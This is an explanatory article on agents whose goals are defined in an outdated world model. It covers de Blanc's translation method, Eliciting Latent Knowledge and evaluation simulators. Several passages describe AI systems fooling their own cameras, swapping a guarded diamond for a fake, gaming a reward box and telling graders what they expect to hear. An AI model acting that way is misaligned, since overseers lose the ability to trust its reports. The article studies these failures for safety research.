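# Agents that plan with a new world model and judge outcomes in an old one

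## Why an agent might keep its old world model

In artificial intelligence theory, an agent is any person or machine that acts in pursuit of a goal. To act well, it needs a world model, which predicts how the world will respond to its actions, and a standard for telling good results from bad ones. In most of the theory, that standard is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each way the world might turn out.

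An agent that keeps learning will eventually replace its world model with a more accurate one. But its goal is defined using concepts from the original model, which the new model may lack. One response is to keep the goal unchanged, so that the agent plans with the new model and judges the outcomes in the old one. Whether such an agent would do what its makers wanted depends on how well the two models correspond and how hard the agent searches for high-scoring plans.

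Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses a delivery drone to separate goals from beliefs. The same machine can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, the drone is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the customer's address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. A change of world model causes a different problem. The drone's new map is excellent and its goal is unchanged, but the goal refers to places that appear only on the old map.

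### World models, states and utility functions

A world model represents the possible states of the world and predicts the effects of the agent's actions on them. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) uses the simplest kind, which has a finite list of states. At each step the agent acts, and the model gives the probability of moving from the present state to each of the others. The new state determines the probability of each observation the agent might make. The agent never sees the state directly and has to infer it from these observations.

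A state is a complete description of the world only as far as the model can describe it. A chess program's model has a state for every arrangement of the pieces but cannot represent the table under the board. The kinds of things and states that a model can represent make up its ontology, so the chess program's ontology includes pieces and squares but not tables. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, points out that philosophers use "ontology" for the study of what really exists, while computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality. The word has the second meaning here.

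A utility function gives each state a number, higher for better. Since an agent seldom knows exactly which state a plan will lead to, it weighs the possibilities. Write P(x | plan) for the probability that a plan leads to state x, and U(x) for the utility of x. The plan's expected utility is then

Σ P(x | plan) × U(x),

where the sum runs over all states x, and the agent picks the plan for which this sum is largest.

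Theorists like this pairing of probabilities and utilities because of a theorem by Leonard Savage, which *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites. If an agent's choices obey certain axioms of rationality, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some world model, and an observer can work out both the model and the utilities from those choices. The paper cautions that an observer might fit such a pair even to an agent that acts at random, so the fit hardly shows that the agent needed to learn a model. In the formula above, the probabilities and the utilities apply to the same states. An agent that predicts in one model and evaluates in another has probabilities over one set of states and utilities over another, and the formula does not specify how to connect them.

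### The ontological crisis

De Blanc argues that programmers who write a utility function by hand have to decide what each of the agent's states is worth, so they need an ontology they can understand, usually one they designed themselves. But an agent that can never go beyond its first ontology will not be very powerful. He therefore considers an agent that starts with an ontology its makers understand and later upgrades it.

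The old model, M0, has states x and predictions P0, and the makers' utility function U0 assigns a number to each x. The agent now believes the new model, M1, a more accurate replacement with states s and predictions P1. But U0 takes an x as input, and M1 has only states s.

De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function does too. Then the agent learns quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model, which may not include them at all. The agent can now predict the region's future better, but it can no longer tell which futures are good. This is called an ontological crisis. The original goal has no definite meaning in the new ontology, and the agent has to give it one before it can plan.

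A physicist would find the example a little odd, since quantum physics also explains temperature. But the physicist knows what the old description in terms of moving atoms was for, whereas the agent has only a formula about atoms and was given no rule for recognising the same quantity under another description.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article that Pärnpuu attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that a working system would probably reach a crisis well before it discovered any new physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent things that its makers already understood. The article separates two difficulties. The makers may not know what the things they care about ultimately consist of, or they may know this and still be unable to find those things in the agent's model.

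If nobody deals with the crisis in advance, the outcome depends on the agent. In 2011, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong ranked the possible outcomes by danger in a table that Pärnpuu reproduces. He rates the danger low if the crisis scrambles the goal so thoroughly that nothing the agent does affects its score. He rates it highest if the goal survives with a lot of noise, because the agent's makers would find the change difficult to detect.

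Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that the crisis was not yet a practical problem because programmers got around it by adjusting their systems by hand. To do that, programmers must be able to understand the model they are adjusting. Ten years later, Levine writes that current training methods produce systems whose own engineers often cannot follow how the systems think, except by reading the text they produce as they reason.

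### Anchoring value in the original ontology

One proposal, which came up in an online discussion of ontological crises, is to anchor the agent permanently to its first ontology. The agent may build whatever models it needs, but it may assign value only in its original concepts. (A softer version would let it adopt new concepts of value after passing a test of agreement with the old ones.)

Such an agent has a planner, which uses M1 to search for plans and predict their results, and a scorer, which uses U0 to rate those results as states of M0. It also needs a link that converts predictions about s into predictions about x, and everything the anchored agent does depends on how good that link is. De Blanc's answer to the crisis was a method for computing such a link.

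Arbital's article describes a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is a convenient choice because its amount seems to have an exact definition, namely the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example therefore keeps the problem of the changing model without requiring a formula for human happiness.

Suppose the makers of a diamond-making agent know chemistry but not nuclear physics. In the old model, carbon atoms are indivisible and identical. Atoms can form and break bonds, but nothing can become a carbon atom or stop being one. U0 counts the carbon atoms that have four carbon neighbours.

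The agent then discovers nuclei. In the new model, a carbon atom has electrons around a nucleus of six protons and a number of neutrons that depends on the isotope. Some isotopes are unstable. A carbon-14 atom in a diamond will eventually decay into nitrogen, although carbon atoms were permanent in the old model. The new model also allows plans that the old one ruled out, since nuclear reactions can make carbon from other elements.

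The makers have preferences about diamonds that they left out of U0 because nothing in their model required them. For instance, they may not want radioactive stones. The intended value, W, of a state in the new model is the value the makers would give that state if they understood it. The design works to the extent that states with a high U0 score also have a high W.

The most obvious reason to keep the old model is that the agent's makers can read the goal. They wrote U0 for a model they understood, so they can check what it counts. They do not have to know what carbon is ultimately made of or find it in the new model every time the agent revises that model, although somebody or something must still find it when building the link. But the goal is only as readable as the ontology behind it. De Blanc warns that programmers may not understand an ontology that an agent has learned from experience,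 so if M0 itself came out of training, keeping it could preserve a goal that nobody was ever able to inspect.

Anchoring also keeps the goal fixed as the agent learns. The agent can discover nuclei, and later whatever they are made of, and U0 will still be the same function of the same states. The noise that worried Armstrong cannot change that function, but it can affect the link between the new model and the old one, where a mistake would change the agent's behaviour just as much and might be no easier to notice.

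An agent also has no reason to discard a shallower model just because it has learned a deeper one. An engineer who knows that an aeroplane consists of atoms still thinks about wings when working on lift, and Arbital's article predicts that any realistic diamond maker will move between levels of description in the same way. Human values seem to depend on keeping the shallower models. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like friends and houses, so people can keep their values while their knowledge of atoms and quarks changes radically.

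That observation supports the proposal only where the old model is a coarser account of the same world. Demski and Garrabrant admit in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens to values when the high level itself shifts. One of Pärnpuu's examples shows why this question matters. A devout Christian helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, then loses her faith but keeps helping them for other reasons. An anchored agent in her position could not give its goal a new basis in this way. It would have to keep rating its actions by how well they pleased a God that its best account of the world does not include.

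Another participant in the online discussion thought that stored examples could resolve the crisis. The makers would label many stones as diamond or something else, and the agent would keep the records. After each change of model, it could look for whatever in the new model best separates the two groups. On this view, the old regularity is still there when nuclei and electrons replace atoms in the model, but finding it takes a different computation.

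Labelled examples are a serious alternative because they let the goal follow the agent's knowledge, but they settle only the distinctions they cover. Ordinary diamonds are almost entirely stable carbon, so no collection of them will show whether a stone of pure carbon-14 should count. Under U0, the stone counts in full and forever, provided that the link reports carbon-14 as carbon. That may well be wrong, but the makers could have found it by reading U0, whereas with labelled examples they would have to see how the agent generalized from them.

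### Goals about sense data, and agents that never leave the old model

Two other designs also spare the agent a crisis, and it is easy to confuse them with anchoring.

The first approach gives the agent a goal about its own sense data. Its camera delivers the same kinds of signal whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms, so a utility function on signals always keeps its meaning. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations and rewards, favours the simpler ones, and acts to get as much reward as it can through a special input channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory. An agent's makers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, which the agent may try to manipulate.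 In the diamond case, according to Arbital's article, an agent that wants its camera to show diamonds can build a device that takes over the camera and shows it pictures of them.

Anchoring avoids this particular failure, and Demski and Garrabrant explain why. Suppose a box issues rewards. An agent whose goal is a high output from the box has an incentive to break into it. But if the agent instead runs each plan's predicted outcome through the box before acting, a plan to break in gets no special credit. The anchored scorer is used in this second way. A plan to seize the scorer and jam its output at the maximum would produce few diamonds, so U0, applied beforehand to the predicted result, rates it poorly. Demski and Garrabrant add that the makers still have to specify the right goal.

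The second design keeps the old ontology for everything, including prediction. Arbital's article describes one such agent, AIXI-atomic, which considers only hypotheses in which the universe is a huge system of classical atoms. This makes diamonds easy to count in any future the agent can imagine. But its universe has nuclei, and the agent has to explain the evidence for them with classical atoms alone. The simplest explanation is probably an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that imaginary computer, though the article does not predict what it would actually do. Allowing other hypotheses but giving them no value does not help much. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the same problem, considers an agent that can believe in nuclear physics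 but whose utility function returns zero for any universe without fundamental carbon atoms. This agent ends up ignoring nearly everything it believes and acting on the tiny remaining chance that the classical picture is true. An anchored agent accepts nuclear physics, plans with it, and uses the old model of permanent carbon atoms only to rate what its plans would produce.

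## Three ways to score a plan in the old model

An agent could score a plan in the old model in three ways. In scoring by translation, it converts each outcome that the new model predicts into the old model's terms and scores the result. In scoring by replay, it runs the whole plan through the old model and scores the outcome which that model predicts. In scoring by interpretation, it uses the new model to predict what its instruments will show and the old model to work out what those readings mean. All three apply U0 to states of the old model, and in familiar circumstances they give nearly the same answer, so it is easy to describe the design without noticing the choice between them.

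For the diamond maker, the choice of scoring method matters when nuclear physics affects the outcome. Suppose the agent cares about how much diamond will exist in about 5,700 years, which is the half-life of carbon-14 (the time it takes for half of it to decay). The agent has three plans.

- Plan A makes 100 kg of ordinary diamond.
- Plan B makes 120 kg of diamond from a stockpile of carbon-14.
- Plan C makes no diamond. It exposes the agent's instruments to a kind of radiation that does not exist in the old model, and the radiation makes them report 1,000 kg.

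For simplicity, let U0 be the number of kilograms of carbon in the stones. The stricter definition, which counts only carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, would give plan B a much lower score, because each atom that decays also stops its neighbours from counting. After one half-life, only about one atom in 32 would still count, and plan B would score less than 4 kg. The agent makes the same choices under either definition.

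### Translating the predicted outcome

Scoring by translation needs a map, φ, from states of the new model to states of the old one. Write π for the plan and φ(x | s) for the probability that the map gives to the old state x when the new state is s. The plan's score is

V(π) = Σₛ P1(s | π) Σₓ φ(x | s) U0(x).

The agent first uses the new model to find how likely the plan is to lead to each new state s. For each s, it looks up the corresponding old states and averages their utilities. Then it averages those results over all the new states, weighting each by its probability. If φ sends every new state to exactly one old state, the inner sum is the utility of that old state.

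For plan A, the new model predicts 100 kg of carbon, which φ maps to carbon in the old model, so the score is 100. For plan B, it predicts stones that contain 60 kg of carbon-14 and 60 kg of nitrogen. The old model has nitrogen atoms too, so there is an obvious way for φ to map the stones, and U0 counts the 60 kg of carbon, giving a score of 60. For plan C, the new model predicts an empty storeroom and a false reading. The corresponding old state also has an empty storeroom, so the score is 0. The agent chooses plan A.

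This procedure uses only the old model's vocabulary. The old law that carbon atoms last forever doesn't affect the score, because φ describes the final state regardless of how the world reached it. If the agent translated the whole history of plan B, it would get a sequence of old states in which carbon turns into nitrogen, which the old model rules out. This isn't a problem as long as U0 depends only on the final state. But a utility function that scored entire histories would have to score one that its makers had never thought possible.

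But the agent needs φ, and building it is a problem in itself. Plan B's score of 60 depends on deciding that carbon-14 counts as carbon. If φ left the isotope out, the plan would score 0.

### Replaying the plan

Scoring by replay avoids the need for a map. The agent feeds the plan's actions to the old model and scores the states that this model predicts:

V(π) = Σₓ P0(x | π) U0(x).

The formula uses nothing from the new model. The two models only need to accept the same actions, such as commands to a diamond press. Plan A scores 100 again. Plan B scores 120 because carbon never decays under the old laws. Plan C scores 0 because none of its actions would make diamond in the old model. The agent therefore chooses plan B.

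Replay uses the old model's rules for how the world changes as well as its vocabulary. It is attractive because the makers understand the entire calculation and could repeat it themselves. The score also doesn't depend on the actual instruments, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with them.

But the agent now uses the new model for little except suggesting plans. Given the same list of plans, it makes the same choice as it would have made before it learned any nuclear physics. It knows that half of plan B's carbon will be gone, but this doesn't affect the score. Someone could therefore win money from it by offering bets on how much carbon would remain. Replay can also undervalue a plan. If the agent found a way to make carbon from other elements, the new model might predict tonnes of diamond, but the score would still be 0 because the reaction is impossible under the old laws.

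The difference between replay and translation depends on the horizon. In one year, 120 kg of carbon-14 loses only about 15 grams, so both procedures give plan B almost the same score and prefer it to plan A. Under translation, the agent switches to plan A only at horizons longer than about 1,500 years, when less than 100 kg of the carbon remains. Someone who tested the two procedures only on short plans would see almost no difference between them.

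### Interpreting the predicted observations

In scoring by interpretation, the models meet at the agent's instruments. Let o stand for a complete set of instrument readings. The score is

V(π) = Σₒ P1(o | π) Σₓ P0(x | o) U0(x).

The agent uses the new model to predict the readings, uses the old model to infer from each set of readings what the old state would be, and scores that state. P0(x | o) is the old model's probability of the old state x given the readings o.

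Plan A leads to readings of 100 kg and scores 100. Plan B leads to readings of 60 kg. The old model cannot explain where the other 60 kg went, but an agent that takes the readings at face value gives the plan 60. Plan C leads to readings of 1,000 kg. The agent can predict in detail how the radiation will disturb its instruments, but the old model does not include that radiation, so the agent infers a storeroom full of diamond and chooses plan C.

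| Scoring by | What it takes from the old model | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Vocabulary | 100 | 60 | 0 | A |
| Replay | Laws of change | 100 | 120 | 0 | B |
| Interpretation | Way of reading evidence | 100 | 60 | 1,000 | C |

The score of 1,000 assumes the agent trusts the readings. A more careful score would also take into account the plan that led to them, replacing P0(x | o) with P0(x | o, π). Suppose the old model gives plan C one chance in a billion of producing 1,000 kg of diamond, and gives the instruments one chance in a million of reporting that amount when there is none. A fault is then about a thousand times more likely than success, and the score drops to about 1 kg. If the old model instead gives the plan one chance in a thousand of success, success is about a thousand times more likely than a fault, and the score is 999 kg.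 The correction helps when the old model clearly predicts that the plan will fail, but much less when the plan is so complicated that the old model gives only a vague idea of what it would do.

### Goals about states and goals about readings

An agent that used one model throughout would not have this trouble. Suppose the new model both predicted the readings and interpreted them, and the agent had a utility function U on the new states. Its score would be

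Σₒ P1(o | π) Σₛ P1(s | o, π) U(s) = Σₛ P1(s | π) U(s).

If the agent expects a plan to leave the storeroom empty, averaging over everything its instruments might show still gives an empty storeroom, so the readings make no difference to the result. This no longer holds when the agent uses the old model to interpret the readings, because the old model assigns the wrong meaning to what the new model predicts.

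*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, describes an agent that uses a single learned model. Its designers specify what they care about, such as the health of a man called John Smith. The agent learns a model of its environment and searches it for something that fits their description. It then infers the state of that thing from all its past observations and actions, and its utility depends on the inferred state. The match between description and model can change as the agent learns more. If nothing fits, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case it finds a match later.

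Hibbard illustrates the design with a small environment of three on-off variables, which normally follow a fixed pattern but have a 1% chance of departing from it at each step. The agent sees two of the variables on displays and gets one unit of utility whenever it correctly names the third. It also has a "delusion box", a switch that makes the displays show anything the agent likes. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves the switch alone, because false displays would hide departures from the pattern and make its guesses about the third variable worse. An agent with a goal about the displays themselves could turn on the box, like the earlier agent that took over its own camera.

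Hibbard points out in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that this protection depends on the environment being partly random. Once an agent has learned a perfectly predictable environment, it can work out the state without looking, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep observing.

Scoring by interpretation in effect gives the agent a goal about its sense data, even though U0 applies to states, as in Hibbard's design. The old model is fixed, so for any given readings the inner sum Σₓ P0(x | o) U0(x) is a fixed number, and the agent chooses plans that lead to readings with high numbers. The old model only determines which readings are good. Taking the plan into account makes the agent more like Hibbard's, which can allow for its own interference with the displays. But the anchored agent can allow only for interference that the old model can represent. It would give no credit for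 a photograph taped over the camera, but the radiation in plan C would still fool it.

Converting a goal about states into a goal about observations is fine if the conversion uses the right model. Everitt and Hutter (2018) do this in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced. They want to compare an agent's utility function with its designer's, but the designer cares about states, whereas the agent's function covers sequences of actions and observations. So they assign each sequence the utility that the designer could expect given that sequence, under the true laws of the environment. They then put this converted function and the agent's own on a common scale and measure misalignment as the average gap between them. Interpretation performs the same conversion but uses the old model's laws instead of the true ones.

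*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives an example of the danger of an inaccurate model. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The anchored agent's new model correctly identifies the pistol, but if the agent scores by interpretation, it can still choose the same plan because the evidence indicates a hair dryer in the old model.

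### The vault and the person watching it

People are in much the same position when they judge the plans of an AI that understands the world better than they do. The AI predicts what they will see, and they interpret that prediction using their own, simpler model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this arrangement in more detail than anyone has examined the anchored agent.

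"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part of the system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

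Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person has to judge them by the footage. A sequence that stops a thief may look exactly like one that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that makes the camera show a diamond regardless of what happens in the room. This is scoring by interpretation, where the footage is o, the person's understanding of rooms and cameras supplies P0, and U0 is high when the diamond is on its pedestal.

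One obvious response is to add cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to depend on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get past all the cameras. The owner would also keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Christiano and colleagues would rather use what the predictor already represents. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robbery, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, which is the latent knowledge of the title. If people could ask whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. They therefore propose to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it.

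They consider two reporters that could result from this training. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. One reporter, the direct translator, works out the values of the person's variables from the predictor's. The person might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports which of the person's values covers it. This is scoring by translation, with the reporter serving as φ.

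The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's internal state. It works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. If the robber has tampered with the camera well enough, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

### Whether training can select the translator

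The training examples come from situations that people understand well enough to label correctly. In these situations, people's conclusions match what happened, so both reporters get every answer right and the examples don't favour the translator. If people mislabel even one case, the examples favour the simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

One of Christiano and colleagues' ideas for breaking the tie is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. The operator knows which trick to look for, so a reporter that copied the observer would get some of these cases wrong. But a simulator could adapt by reasoning more thoroughly than the observer while still using only human concepts. It would then catch any trick a person could have thought of, but miss one that depended on physics unknown to people.

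Another idea is to prefer simpler reporters. The human simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, while the direct translator needs only the definitions that connect the person's concepts to the predictor's. This preference favours the translator only while those definitions are simpler than the person's model. The person's model has a fixed size, but the definitions may get longer as the predictor grows and its workings become less like the person's, until the simulator is the simpler of the two.

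The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, later held a prize competition for proposals. One kind of proposal would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a simulator was expected to ignore most of that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* describe how a bad reporter could still earn the reward. It works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then uses the predictor's internal state to pick one at random, so its answers vary as required without revealing any more of the truth.

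The makers of an anchored agent might escape some of these difficulties. If they write φ themselves, they know that the agent is translating. But if they train φ on examples labeled by applying the old model to instrument readings, they may get the equivalent of a human simulator. The agent would then score plans by interpretation even though its makers designed it to score them by translation, and they could not tell the difference on ordinary cases.

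Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions that already have a clear answer in the person's terms, and set aside borderline ones such as whether carbon-14 makes a real diamond. Finding the clear answer can still take some care when the person's theory is wrong. In one example, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI's model has viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to report miasma, because something real causes the pattern of illness that the word was meant to explain. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should not report miasma, even though people would probably blame it. The boundaries are fuzzy, and the researchers would not count a mistake about miasma as a failure of a training method. But the example suggests that old terms can remain useful after the theory behind them has failed,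 as long as the AI applies them according to the real cause rather than what people would conclude.

In 2021, they hoped to make significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally explain the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent honest if it answers each question with the value that is most probable under its own model. An "evaluation simulator" instead answers with the best guess of the person or system that grades it. An agent is robustly capable if its behaviour remains optimal when its environment changes.

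One of their examples is an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to tell whether code is correct. Suppose every label is right. The AI could have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal during training, and they give different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, in such cases, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, a training method that doesn't favor any robustly capable agent over another may still produce a simulator.

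The result for error-free training is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that the method can produce a simulator, but does not estimate how often it would. It also does not rule out methods that do have a preference, for instance because they examine the agent's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model to respond to oversight of varying quality, then instructs it in use to respond as if to an ideal evaluator. This might draw out knowledge that no actual evaluator could check. But the model has to extrapolate the ideal evaluator from the ones in training, and the argument of Friedl and colleagues gives reason to doubt that good behaviour in training guarantees the right extrapolation.

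Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even without an old ontology to translate into. They leave differing ontologies to future work, and ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

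## Translating new states into old ones

Scoring by translation depends on φ, the map from new states to old ones. The makers could write φ by hand, but then they would have to understand every new model the agent learns. De Blanc proposes computing φ from the two models.

### Matching two models by their behaviour

De Blanc writes the probabilities in each model as tables. Each action has a table T, which gives the probabilities of moving between states and has one column for each present state. A table A gives the probabilities of the sensor readings. The two models must have the same actions and readings, because these depend on the agent's body, not its beliefs.

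The translation φ is also a table, with a column for every new state and a row for every old one. Each column adds up to 1.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. He thinks the second case will often arise, because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

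To make "nearly" precise, he adds a second table, φ⁻¹, that translates old states into new ones, though it need not be a true inverse of φ. With both tables, each model can simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent can translate its present state with φ, apply the old model's table for that action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

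De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution and q is an approximation, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) log₂(p(i) / q(i)).

The divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who expects the approximation q when the true distribution is p. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If an event is certain and q gives it a probability of 1/2, the divergence is one bit, and at 1/4 it is two bits. If q gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

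For two tables, De Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₐ D(T1ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T0ᵃφ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σₐ D(T0ᵃ ‖ φT1ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹),

where a runs over the actions. (His printed formula has an extra table in each of the two sensor terms, which would make the sizes incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

### A corridor with an extra cell

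De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. He allows, though he finds it less natural, that the agent might stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

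His program uses hill-climbing, which starts from random tables and keeps making small changes that reduce the total divergence. Different starts led to several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The best of 10 runs gave the translation below. The last column applies it to the goal of standing in old cell 3, which de Blanc does not consider.

| New cell | Old counterpart | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 3 |
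|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over to the new model because one sensor reading identifies the right end in both models. The inner cells all give the same sensor reading, so φ can distinguish them only by how the agent moves between them.

The old model has four cells, so it cannot exactly simulate the new model, which has five. Suppose the agent is in new cell 2 and steps right, which always takes it to new cell 3. In the simulation, φ sends new cell 2 to old cell 2, and the old model moves the agent to old cell 3. φ⁻¹ then sends old cell 3 to new cell 3 with a probability of only 0.283, and usually to new cell 4. This one prediction adds about 1.8 bits to the total.

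De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds at the ends of the corridor but not at the middle cell. A round trip from new cell 3 returns there with probability 0.276, which is lower than the probability of ending in either neighbouring cell (0.360 and 0.355).

### What a half-valued outcome means

If the goal is to stand in old cell 3, the agent will go to new cell 4 whenever it can, whatever the value of the middle cell. That value matters when the agent has to take a risk. Suppose the agent can either stay in the middle cell or accept a gamble that puts it in new cell 4 or at the left end. It will gamble only if the chance of reaching new cell 4 is above 49.6%.

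The agent knows exactly where it is, even though its behaviour looks like that of an agent that isn't sure. No measurement could determine which of the four old cells it is in, because the corridor never had those cells. The 0.496 comes from fitting one set of tables to another.

One could take it as a matter of degree, so that standing in the middle cell achieves about half of the goal. One could also take it as doubt about what the makers meant, since they may or may not accept the middle cell as "cell 3". Both interpretations lead to the same choice in the gamble, but only the second gives the agent a reason to ask the makers what they meant. If the middle cell is simply half as good, the agent has nothing to find out by asking.

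The two readings also differ over risk. With 100 agents in the middle cells of 100 such corridors, the total is 49.6 if the value is a matter of degree, but either 100 or 0 if it expresses doubt about one instruction. An agent that maximises expected utility treats these cases alike, though its makers might not. The value is also a poor estimate of the probability that the makers would accept the middle cell, because the fitting procedure used no evidence about what they wanted.

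A less specific goal avoids this problem. If the makers only want the agent to stay away from the ends, old cells 2 and 3 both have a value of 1, and the middle cell scores 0.999. So whether φ is good enough depends on which states U0 values differently. De Blanc's total does not depend on U0 and weights every state equally, including states that nobody cares about.

### The limits of the method

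De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states vary continuously. In practice, he expects the agent's makers to specify a family of possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on, which is possible only if they can describe the family in advance.

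The local optima are also a problem because an agent that ran the search again could get a different φ, and therefore different preferences. It could then lose money if it had already made trades under the first φ.

Matching by structure alone can also reverse a goal. Suppose the old model includes a hidden coin that never affects anything the agent sees or does. Heads and tails then play identical roles, so a φ that swaps them fits as well as one that doesn't. An agent that wanted the coin to show heads might end up wanting tails.

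The old model's false laws, such as the permanence of carbon, can also affect φ. If φ sent carbon-14 only to carbon, and φ⁻¹ sent carbon only to carbon, the simulation would give no probability to carbon-14 decaying into nitrogen, so the divergence would be infinite. The best-fitting tables must therefore give a small probability either to translating carbon-14 as nitrogen or to translating the old carbon back into nitrogen. The makers would hardly notice such a small error, but they might notice a larger one if the two models disagreed about something more common than radioactive decay.

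### States without a counterpart

De Blanc's method assigns every new state to some old state, however poor the match, because each column of φ adds up to 1. In Armstrong's account of how models change, a new state may have no old counterpart.

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as the pressure in a room or the momentum of a particle. E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to work. For Newtonian mechanics, E would contain only environments in which quantum and relativistic effects are small. Q gives the probability of some facts about an environment, given others.

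A new model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, is a refinement of M if it covers at least the same environments and makes better predictions, or equally good ones more simply. To compare the two models, Armstrong uses a map q from all or part of E* onto E, meaning that every old environment corresponds to at least one new one.

His example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas in the same way for every gas. A refined model adds one feature, the volume taken up by the molecules themselves, and uses the van der Waals equation, which differs from gas to gas. The map q drops the added feature, so it sends different gases under the same conditions to the same old state, and U0 gives them the same value.

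Some new environments have no image under q. For one mole of gas in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar, while the van der Waals equation gives about 22.4 bar if the gas is carbon dioxide. Forgetting the added feature leaves a pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas that the old law does not allow together. Each number still makes sense by itself, so an agent with a goal about pressure could reasonably read off the pressure, but it would then be extending the goal to a state the old model doesn't cover.

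If q translates a new state s into an old one, the value of s must be U0(q(s)). U0 does not constrain the values of other new states. The diamond maker faces a more extreme case with matter like the interior of a neutron star, which is too dense to contain atoms. The old model describes everything in terms of atoms and bonds, so the agent cannot even calculate a familiar quantity for such matter.

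Suppose U0 adds a point for each kilogram of diamond and subtracts points for damage to the surroundings, down to a minimum of −1,000. Plan D is certain to make 100 kg of diamond. Plan E uses a very powerful press, with a 90% chance of making 200 kg and a 10% chance of crushing the stones into matter without atoms. The choice between the plans depends on the default value assigned to matter without atoms.

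| Default for matter without atoms | Score of plan D | Score of plan E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 180 | E |
| Worst value (−1,000) | 100 | 80 | D |
| Nearest old state, judged by density of particles | 100 | 200 | E |
| No verdict, and the agent ignores the outcome | 100 | 200 | E |
| No verdict, and the agent rejects the plan | 100 | None | D |

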